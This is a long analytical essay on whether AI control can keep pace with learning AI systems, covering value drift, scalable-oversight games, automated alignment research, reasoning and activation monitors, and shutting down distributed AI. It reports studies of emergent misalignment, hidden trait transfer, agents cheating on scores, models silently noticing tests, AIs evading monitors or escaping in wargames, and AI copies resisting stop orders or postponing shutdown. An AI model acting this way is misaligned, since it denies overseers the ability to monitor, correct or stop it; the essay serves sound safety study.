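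But Eigen's formula assumes that the original reproduces faster than its mutants. In the theory of substrate-needs convergence, the mutant reproduces faster, so σ is below 1 and no copying accuracy can satisfy the condition. More accurate copying only delays the first successful mutant. Once that mutant appears, the original's survival depends on whether something removes the mutants quickly enough, as in the race between *s* and *c*.

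### Sandberg's threshold for AI

Anders Sandberg, a futurist and philosopher, applied von Neumann's result to AI in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*. He suggested that AI might also have a threshold, above which developers could combine unreliable systems into extremely reliable ones. He thought they might cross it within a few years but added, "I don't think anybody knows where it is."

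Error correction could make AI much more reliable on long tasks. An AI with a one in 1,000 chance of getting each step wrong would complete a 1,000-step task without error only 37% of the time. If three AIs with unrelated errors voted on every step, they would do so 99.7% of the time.

However, AI models often make related errors, as the panels of judges showed. If a tenth of each AI's errors are shared by all three, the success rate falls from 99.7% to about 90%. Anyone can also look up the correct output of von Neumann's gates, but not the correct vote on whether to release a new solvent. Sandberg's threshold is therefore most plausible for work that somebody can check, such as programming, and least plausible for judgements about what an AI should value.

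Sandberg expects reliable AI to be useful for watching other AIs and raising the alarm. But he points out that AI has to become reliable before it can transform the world, so crossing the threshold would make good monitors possible and also produce far more capable systems for them to monitor.

### Preserving goals for a very long time

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital storage can hold complicated values, error correction can keep the record exact, and copies in many places can survive local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent action would then interrupt such an institution. The argument applies to good and bad goals alike,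 including a dictator's.

Shulman had earlier made a similar point about self-copying space probes. A probe would carry so much technical knowledge that instructions to create welfare at the end of its journey might add only a billionth to its storage. When Remmelt Ellen asked Landry about this, Landry replied that such a small instruction could not govern so large a system, just as one person could not direct 100,000 people shouting in an auditorium. Size is a poor guide to what an instruction can control, since a short one can stop a very long program. Landry's more serious objection is that the instruction is underspecified. The probe would need a great deal of its learned knowledge to interpret what "create welfare" means and when to start.

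Ellen also argued that probes free to mutate would use resources better than rigid ones and crowd them out. How soon this would happen depends on how much rigidity slows growth. If it slowed growth by only a billionth per generation, mutating probes that started as one in a million would need about 14 billion generations to match the rigid ones in number. If giving up some kinds of learning slowed growth by 1%, they would need about 1,400. Storage takes few resources, so the lock-in argument depends on whether giving up learning also slows growth very little, or on whether whoever holds the goals can keep rivals from starting.

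A commenter under *The Control Problem* proposed solving the whole problem at the outset by having a first aligned AI take only one action, designing a second AI. The second AI would have enough error-correcting codes that its copies would get corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death". It would then take over the world and steer it with no rivals.

This is reasonable as a claim about stored bits. Suppose the second AI consists of 10¹⁶ bits, a little over a petabyte, and keeps 101 copies of itself. Even if every bit in every copy had a 1% chance of flipping each year, a yearly majority vote among the copies would keep the chance of losing any bit in a trillion years below 1 in 10⁴⁴. A fault in the voting machinery would be a far greater danger than random flips.

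The proposal is much weaker as a claim about behaviour. The first AI avoids feedback from the world because it acts only once, but the second has to run the world, so it must observe, learn and respond. The first AI would have to foresee how that learning could change its successor without having watched such a system at work. Even with no rival AIs, there would still be selection among the second AI's own parts.

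### Harm from perfect copies

Ellen accepts that error-correcting codes work at the level of bits, but he replied to the same commenter that each higher level of a system brings new kinds of error that the lower levels' methods cannot recognise. Spare copies reveal a flipped bit, and a checksum reveals a garbled message. Neither reveals malicious software that arrived intact, so computers also need virus scanners. A neural network can still learn a harmful response from data that passes a virus scan.

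The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in 1996, shows that software can fail without being corrupted. Its guidance computers ran code from the slower Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the rocket's sideways speed produced a number too large for the space the code had reserved, and the computer shut down. The backup computer had just failed in the same way, and the rocket soon broke up. Every copy of the code was accurate, so error correction would have preserved the fault. The failure could have been avoided only by testing the whole system in its new setting, where running the code with Ariane 5's planned flight path would have exposed the fault.

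An AI's settings keep changing as long as it keeps learning. Harm can also arise without a single bit of its programs changing. For example, one of the factory AI's programs might buy from whichever supplier delivers fastest, while another adds solvent until the equipment is clean. Both might work well for years, until a fast new supplier sends a stickier material and much more solvent ends up in the soil.

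*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Ellen, 2025) makes a broader version of this objection: evolution works through all the physical interactions between an AI's parts and their surroundings, while a control algorithm works only through the computations the hardware carries out. Selection can therefore act on effects that never appear in the AI's data. That is true, but a physical effect matters to selection only if it changes what persists or gets copied. If a single office in the factory AI decides what every new plant receives, it can block a variant without knowing all its effects. Blocking variants becomes much harder once machines repair and copy one another locally.

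Ellen also worries about delay, because inspecting a change takes far longer than running it, and an AI can't pause all its parts while it inspects them. But it could keep running its approved parts and hold back new ones. That would slow its learning, so safety would again be a competitive disadvantage.

### What to compare a learning system with

An error-correcting code restores a program to its original state, but a learning AI is supposed to change, so somebody has to decide which changes count as errors. Shulman conceded this in reply to Ellen, writing that codes keep the same programs available for aeons but "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning". He added that other things might keep those changes stable, whether the properties they preserved were good or terrible.

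One option is to freeze an AI's values while letting its knowledge change. If the AI stored its goals in a separate file, ordinary error-correcting codes could preserve the file almost indefinitely. But people seem to hold their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, and a trained network may do the same. Even a separate file would need interpreting. Suppose the factory AI's file forbids it to release poisons, but what it learns about chemistry gradually leads it to stop classing some substances as poisons. The AI would then release more and more of the substances the rule was meant to forbid, even though the file had not changed.

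Another option is to keep the whole original AI in an archive and restart it now and then to judge its successor. Measuring rods illustrate the benefit. If a workshop cuts each rod to match the previous one, with an error of up to a millimetre, the hundredth rod could be ten centimetres off. The error probably would be close to ten centimetres if customers preferred longer rods and the workshop always copied the best seller. If the workshop instead matches every rod to the first, none is more than a millimetre off.

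A reference standard can itself drift. For over a century, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder near Paris. By the late twentieth century, its mass and those of its official copies had diverged by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed. A digital archive avoids this problem because its copies can be exact.

Restarted after fifty years, the archived AI wouldn't understand the new chemistry, and the AI under review would probably write its briefing. If the AI under review had drifted, it might leave out whatever its predecessor would have objected to, even without intending to deceive. But the archived AI could return to its original state after every case, so one misleading briefing would not affect how it judged the next case. It could also question several versions from different years and look for the point where their answers diverged. The archived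 AI could still make serious errors of judgement, but they would be separate errors rather than a cumulative drift in its values.

### Drift in existing models

Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues gave models a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over long tasks. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. The drift happened within a single task while the models' weights stayed fixed, so restarting the model would have removed it.

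Training can change a model more lastingly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples had asked for the same flawed code for a security class. Someone who checked only the code would have found no difference between the two sets of examples.

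In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that traits can pass between models through data that looks harmless. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. This worked only when the two models shared a base model. The result is the best evidence so far for the kind of hidden inheritance that Ellen's argument requires, since the parts of one AI might well share a base model and learn from one another's outputs.

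Both changes were easy to detect by asking the models suitable questions before and after training, which is what comparison with an archive would involve. Correction can also take little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

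These experimenters knew which trait to look for because they had caused it, and they followed the models through only one task or a few rounds of training, whereas the effects of *s* and *c* build up over many rounds of copying. Developers could partly test whether *c* is high enough by planting harmless variants with a known advantage among an AI's programs and asking a separate team, which didn't know what the variants were, to find and remove them. If the team removed less than 9.1% of the variants with a 10% advantage in each round, those variants would spread, showing that the developers' checks were too slow even for drift they had designed.

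## Whether AI overseers keep up with the AIs they check

A monitor that votes, a gate that accepts updates and an archived AI that judges its successor all have to tell good work from bad. Petillo's formula gives control and its burden different growth rates but doesn't include a way to measure them. Researchers can partly test whether overseers keep up by having one AI try to get something past another and recording how each side's success changes as the models improve.

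Much depends on how strong the overseer is compared with the AI it checks. People overseeing a superintelligence would be far weaker, and so would an archived factory AI judging a successor from fifty years later. Dakara's shards and monitors are parts of the AI they guard, so they could be its equals, as could the fast deputies who might help Aguirre's slow executive. A weaker overseer may not understand what it is checking, while an equal one can, but it may repeat the AI's mistakes and people have to trust it too. Carlsmith's safety loop, in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, needs an overseer only slightly weaker than the AI it checks, but a new one every generation.

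### Four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games between a *Guard*, which does the checking, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

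The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models were too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once models played perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern.

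The slope of the rising part is how much skill in the game a model gains for each extra point of general ability. The slopes for the Guard and the Houdini are thus rough, measurable counterparts of Petillo's *a* and *b*. The last column below gives the estimated chance of successfully overseeing an AI 400 points stronger in general ability, with whatever number of intermediate overseers works best.

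| Game | The Guard's task | As general ability rises | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
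| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

These are poor results for a weaker overseer. Debate's higher success rate is less impressive because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The success rates fall further as the overseer gets weaker relative to the AI it checks.

The slopes are more encouraging, because Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in three of the four games. The fitted lines imply that the Guard's chances in those games would rise if both sides improved together and the gap between them stayed at 400 points. The Guard's chances fall in the study's estimates because the first trusted Guard stays the same while its target gets stronger. The results therefore give reason for pessimism about people overseeing ever more capable AI, but also for some optimism about overseers that improve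 along with it.

Backdoor Code had the opposite result, which matters because AI now writes much of the software that AI companies use. But stronger Houdinis did better there mainly because more of their flawed programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those written by stronger Houdinis were no more likely to get past the Guard.

### Chains of overseers

If an AI is too much more capable than its overseer to be checked directly, people could use a chain of overseers. An AI they trust would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

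Suppose people trust one AI and want to oversee another that is 800 points stronger. In this example, both slopes are 1, and a Guard has a 400-point lead over a Houdini of the same general ability because checking is easier than evading. The last column shows what happens without that lead.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed | The same, without the lead |
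|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

With the lead, four steps work best and more than triple the chance of success, but without it every added step lowers that chance. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in general. A chain helps when the Guard would beat a Houdini of equal strength, and a single step is best otherwise. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a limited range of gaps in strength, and one step was best beyond that range. A plan to have each AI check its successor therefore depends on how well overseers do against AIs about as strong as they are, even though its purpose is to let weak overseers control strong AIs.

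A chain also has to hold again for each new generation. If each attempt has a chance *p* of failing for good, and a new attempt comes every τ years, the chance of keeping control drops by half every

$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

years. With a 5% chance of failure and one generation a year, that is 13.5 years. With two generations a year, it is less than seven.

### What the games can support

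The percentages are not forecasts. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. Another language model narrated the wargames and decided who had won. Many of the hidden flaws in the code would have been obvious to a person. The calculations for chains assume that the steps are independent, but the experimenters only played single steps, and an AI that deceived its overseer at the second step might well sabotage the third. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and a straight line fitted to weak models may not hold for stronger ones.

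Some of these flaws make oversight look too easy, because an AI with aims of its own might try harder than one playing a part. Others make it look too hard, because a real overseer could limit the AI's access, check its work repeatedly and call in a person.

The games show fairly well that the growth rates differ from task to task, so whether *a* is larger than *b* probably depends on the task. Designers also have some control over which is larger, since they can favour arrangements like debate, where extra ability seems to help the judge more than the debaters.

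### AI agents as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could fix the faults an overseer finds. For each of ten common faults, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. Training took about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program then scored the retrained model. The agents read one another's results before trying again.

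The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 88% closes 80% of the gap to 100%. The score was a geometric mean across several tests of each fault, so the agents had to do well on all of them, and no improvement on any one test would reduce the score to zero.

| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
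|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
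| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it should express doubt | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the best methods also improved the models on a test that the agents were never told about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

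For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each with a published paper on one of the faults, spent up to eight hours devising ideas for seven of them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed or revise them, whereas the agents tried around 150 methods per fault and the study reported the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how well that method works. The result shows that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to each researcher, but not that they have better ideas.

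Most of this was a strong AI repairing much weaker ones, whereas the hard case is a weaker AI repairing a stronger one. In an early experiment closer to the hard case, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, using only about 2,400 training examples, the retrained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. However, the gap in ability between the two models was tiny, and nothing suggests that the stronger one was resisting. The result is good evidence that an AI can help to align a cooperative successor, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI could help to align a hostile one.

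The study also includes a small test of an overseer equal to the agents it checks, since both ran on Opus 4.8. The overseer caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, and none of these became a reported result. Nobody knows how much cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

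### Work that looks right

Critics of automated safety research worry that an AI could produce work that is wrong but convinces its reviewers. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests partly for this reason. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that flawed human judgement can miss errors when there is no other way to tell whether the work is right.

Even the established tests missed a problem. Each retrained model had to pass a check that it hadn't lost general ability. All ten winning models passed, but Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that all ten got worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points out of 100. The check used so few questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops might be chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't. People who read only that the models had passed would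 have missed this decline.

The problem could be much larger where reviewers have only their judgement to rely on. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 safety arguments, of which 100 are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, they approve 90 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones. If a better AI wrote 500 sound arguments out of 1,000, reviewers with the same acceptance rates would approve 450 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones. But if training on reviewers' approval also made the AI's unsound arguments more persuasive, so that reviewers accepted 60% of them, they would approve 300 unsound arguments, more than the 180 they approved from the weaker AI.

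Carlsmith responds to this objection in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* by arguing that some kinds of safety research are much easier to evaluate than others. Some research tries to improve a measurable score, and some is ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, such as arguments about whether an AI that behaves well in tests would still do so once it had real power. Carlsmith thinks people have a fair chance of safely automating the first two kinds. They could then use a huge amount of that automated work to get better at judging the third, for example by building tools that read a model's internals or by studying how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. People could also judge conceptual work partly by how the AI produced it, if they had good reason to trust the process.

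This seems like the right place to start, and the ten faults support it, since agents made rapid progress once they had tests to work against. The second step is much less certain. Experiments on today's models help with the conceptual question only if those models resemble later ones in the ways that matter, and whether they do is itself a conceptual question. Agents could also raise every score in use without reducing a danger that nobody has written a test for, such as the factory's solvent. Carlsmith's reply narrows the gap in people's judgement, but somebody still has to judge when it is narrow enough.

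### Monitors that read internal activity

Checking an AI's finished work isn't enough if it might deliberately mislead its reviewers, so overseers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that the limits of this monitoring are poorly understood and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

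There are signs that this has begun. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the best evidence for Landry's side, because an increase in capability directly weakened a safeguard people were relying on.

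The alternative is to read the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while working. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of the model being studied. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild them. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output.

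This kind of overseer starts as a copy of the model, so it can improve as the model does. But training rewards its descriptions for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true. The two copies might therefore settle on wording that rebuilds the numbers well but misleads a human reader. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods for this reason, which takes time.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It is unclear what this change means for whether oversight can keep pace. Partial tools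 may be enough for safety, but two leading teams have stopped relying on the complete understanding that would have answered many doubts about control.

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no monitor based on language can be completely sound, whether it reads a model's output or translates its activations, because the model computes with numbers and language may not capture what it is doing. Mickens would back up the monitors with restrictions that don't depend on interpreting the model. One is taint tracking, in which software labels everything that comes from the model and stops it from influencing chosen parts of the system. In a factory, this would stop anything the AI wrote from changing the list of permitted chemicals, even indirectly. Like the pressure rules around the reactor, taint tracking works however capable the AI becomes,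 but judging a new medicine still requires an overseer that understands the work.

### Whether safety work speeds up as much

Overseers have less time to improve if the AIs they check are improving faster. The best public estimate of this speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

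*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and drop to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can be fairly confident that development has sped up, but much less confident that its pace has doubled.

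A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

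$$\text{speed-up in methods} = \sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

as long as the computing power stays the same, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because each discovery makes the next one harder, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

METR's figure covers capability, and safety work may not speed up equally, though some of it clearly has sped up. Anthropic aimed to build a method that would match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for this in October 2026, almost three months early. As with the ten faults, this work has a clear test of success, because an attack either gets past a safeguard or doesn't.

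Cotra's formula suggests that scarce computing power would hold safety research back about as much as capability research. With ten times the labour and no extra computing power, either kind of research would go about 3.2 times as fast. But nothing technical prevents a company from doubling safety research's share of its chips, and safety research would then go about 4.5 times as fast.

Human review is harder to expand. If people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

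$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If AI does its share of the work 10 times as fast as people (*s* = 10), a project that needs people for 5% of the work goes 6.9 times as fast, and one that needs them for 30% goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the second project would go no more than 3.3 times as fast. Safety work probably has the larger share that needs people (*h*), because people have good reason not to let an AI approve its own safeguards.

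METR's own work shows that careful review causes delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. A company working at double its former speed would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 32 weeks.

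The biggest limit is likely to be a lack of tests that people can trust. The agents in Anthropic's study could try 150 methods because each took half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect more serious faults to appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and they warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each trial took two days, five agents in parallel would need 60 days to try 150 methods. More chips would shorten the total, but each trial would still have to run long enough for the fault to appear.

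Even if the burden and control both grew twice as fast, people would be less safe than before. In the earlier example, the burden would overtake control after 45 years instead of 90. Laws and public debate would not speed up at all. The solvent in the soil under a factory would still take twenty years to do visible damage, and by then the AI would have gone through what used to be forty years of development.

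## Defenders that limit themselves or shut down

An AI whose safeguards can't keep up with its growth could stop growing. Dakara pointed out to Petillo that an aligned superintelligence could follow Landry's argument as well as people can. If it was convinced, it would have good reason to stop improving itself or to become simpler, since a smaller system is easier to watch. If it found a mistake, it could keep improving itself.

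The claim that the control burden grows faster than the capacity for control does not apply to this kind of restraint. The case against such restraint rests instead on the other premise of Petillo's formula, that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent disaster.

### Ways of holding back

In one of Dakara's proposals, the AI keeps its abilities but gives up the machinery it uses to modify itself. Dakara would still call a program superintelligent if it could answer the deepest questions in physics from an ordinary chat window. Petillo, restating Dakara's objection, described an AI that refuses to automate some tasks it could easily do, so that it always needs people to keep it running. Dakara also imagined an AI that works for 20 years, gives people technology that helps them survive, and then destroys itself.

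Petillo doubted that an AI without learning would be worth much, writing that "you aren't left with much". People would build a superintelligence to do things they can't manage without one, such as preventing ecological collapse, and jobs that large set a minimum for its capability and therefore for its control burden. Petillo also thought the problem lay in learning itself, because a system that learns changes in ways it can't foresee.

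But a frozen AI could do a great deal. The factory AI could stop learning once it had found cures for a hundred diseases, and people could keep making the medicines for centuries. Health workers used a vaccine and a simple forked needle to eradicate smallpox, which had killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Petillo's point holds better for jobs where the world keeps changing, such as watching for new diseases. If 5% of a frozen AI's remaining up-to-date knowledge went out of date each year, nearly two-thirds of what it started with would be out of date after 20 years.

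*Substrate Needs Convergence* defines Landry's theory as covering only self-sufficient machinery, so an AI that always needed human maintenance would fall outside it. The technicians could stop such an AI by not coming to work. But the dependence might not last. If a technician takes a day to reach a broken machine, for example, plants that need fewer visits lose less time. If the AI copies its programs from the plants that lose the least time, it will gradually need technicians less, without ever deciding to.

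People might also come to depend on the AI more than it depends on them. If its factories made all the world's insulin, withholding technicians for a month would kill patients, so nobody would want to do it. To keep that option, people would need a fixed rule about who may replace the parts, and enough insulin from elsewhere to last through a stoppage.

### The villager and the werewolf

A commenter under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* told a story about why an aligned AI might accept such limits. A werewolf bites a villager who has spent his life protecting his neighbours. The shaman tells him that at the next full moon he will become a monster, forget who he is and kill everyone. There is no cure, and no cage will hold him. The commenter asked what the villager would do. One answer in the thread was that he would kill himself before he turned, and that a more capable man would first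 make sure no other werewolf could bite the villagers.

Landry objected that the story assumes its conclusion, because it starts with an AI that is already aligned and stays aligned, which is impossible according to the theory. Landry added that the word "protect" already implies control over what happens to the villagers, and that control has limits.

The storyteller replied that the villager does not stay aligned, which is the point of the story. Petillo's post grants that the AI starts out aligned, so a reply can too. Killing yourself to save a village is also physically possible. If people can work out that an AI will turn on them, a superintelligence that wants what they want can too, and will want to prevent it.

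The storyteller has the stronger argument. The story does assume that the villager cares about his neighbours and learns the truth in time, but he only has to control himself until the full moon, not everything that happens to them.

Landry's next objection, which is harder to answer, is that an AI that concluded lasting alignment was impossible might give up the goal and keep itself running, especially if it cared about anything else, such as building better successors. This doesn't follow from the impossibility alone, since a man who learns that he can't protect his village forever can still care a great deal about not being the one who destroys it. But an AI with several aims might well keep postponing its shutdown. The factory AI, for example, could always find another disease that it was a year away from curing.

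The villager also knows what his condition is and that he will change at the full moon, whereas value drift has no predictable date. If the factory AI's values had drifted over ten years of retraining and its owners then asked whether it had become dangerous enough to shut down, it would judge the question by its drifted values.

It would be safer for the AI to decide at the start, while its values were still good, and to put the decision where its later versions couldn't change it. With a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether the AI has drifted, but the date may fall in the middle of an epidemic, when the AI hasn't drifted and everybody wants an extension.

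### Switching off an AI that is everywhere

Landry pointed out that, unlike the villager, who has only one body to deal with, a superintelligence would have many parts, and some might be just misaligned enough to want to preserve themselves. Dakara replied that the AI could turn itself into a single whole, just as a person's arm doesn't stay behind when the person jumps off a cliff. In Dakara's view, if the AI decided to fly into the Sun, its monitors would replace any part that refused to go, and would probably have caught that part long before.

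When a person falls off a cliff, their arm falls too because it is attached, and it dies because it shares the body's blood supply. Copies of a program in separate buildings aren't connected in these ways, so shutting down one would not by itself stop the others. By the time the factory AI was due to shut down, it might have a million copies running in plants, lorries, hospitals and power stations around the world.

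Suppose 999,000 of those copies obey a stop order 99.99% of the time, and the other 1,000 obey it only 10% of the time. Some of the 1,000 are hospital backups, which engineers built to keep running when they lose contact. Others have bad connections, and a few have learned to treat a stop order as a fault. After one order, about 100 ordinary copies and 900 resistant ones are still running, so the resistant share has risen from 0.1% to 90%. After ten orders, no ordinary copies are running, but about 350 resistant ones are.

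If those 350 can copy themselves, the AI may grow back from the parts that are hardest to switch off, just as an infection can return from the resistant bacteria that an antibiotic leaves behind. Dakara's other designs could make this worse, because monitors that quickly repair failed parts might also restart parts that people stopped on purpose.

Engineers could instead give each copy of the defender a permission that expires after a week unless renewed, so that a copy that lost contact would stop by itself. But a network failure lasting more than a week would also stop the defence, and a copy that no longer checked its permission would keep running.

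Relying on human maintenance also makes a defensive AI easier to retire. If the 900 copies left running after the first shutdown order couldn't repair or copy themselves, and a fifth of those remaining broke down every year, only about one would still be running after 30 years. An AI that had spent 20 years learning to do without technicians would be much harder to retire.

### How long a defender has to last

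Landry told Dakara that the chance of something terrible keeps rising the longer a superintelligence runs, so even a 20-year plan can't provide benefits without risk. Dakara answered that defences only have to hold for as long as people need the AI, which might be 20 years or less. Both claims can be true, and how much each one matters depends on the chance of disaster in each year the AI runs.

With a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance of getting through *t* years without catastrophe is

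$$S(t) = (1 - h)^t$$

If a defender has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has a 98% chance of running for 20 years without a failure, but only a 37% chance of running for 1,000. A design that is too risky to use permanently could therefore be quite good for temporary use.

A hazard that keeps falling gives a very different result. If it starts at *h*₀ and declines smoothly, halving every *T* years, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is

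$$S(\infty) = e^{-h_0 T / \ln 2}$$

A hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years leaves about an 87% chance of surviving forever. It starts ten times as high as the constant hazard but is far safer over a thousand years. Landry expects the hazard to rise, and the last row below shows an example.

| Yearly hazard | 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
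| Starts at 1%, halves every ten years | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.1%, doubles every ten years | 96% | Less than 1 in a million | Practically zero |

So even if Landry is right that the hazard grows over time, an AI that reliably shuts down after 20 years could be a reasonable risk, provided its hazard starts low and doesn't double much faster than in this example. Landry's estimates of when disaster would come range from a few generations to a few hundred years.

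Stopping self-improvement might also lower the hazard over time. New machines tend to fail more often at first, until engineers have found the worst faults. If an AI stopped redesigning itself, engineers could look for its faults without each redesign adding new ones. But the world around the AI would keep changing, so the hazard could eventually rise again.

What happens after the shutdown matters more than the 20 years before it. Suppose people would otherwise face a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The AI adds a single risk of 4% while it runs, then leaves behind medicines and sensors that cut the yearly chance to 0.1%. After about 40 years, the lower yearly risk makes up for the added 4%. Including that 4%, the chance of surviving the first thousand years after the shutdown is 35%, compared with 14% without the AI. The AI could instead reduce the chance of survival if it leaves behind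 something dangerous, such as a design that anyone can use to build another superintelligence.

### The guardian angel

Dakara compared an aligned superintelligence to a guardian angel. It can't foresee everything, and a bioterrorist might get past it, but the bioterrorist would have an easier time without it because people foresee even less. Dakara argued that a person would surely accept a powerful angel that promised to act in their interest for as long as it could.

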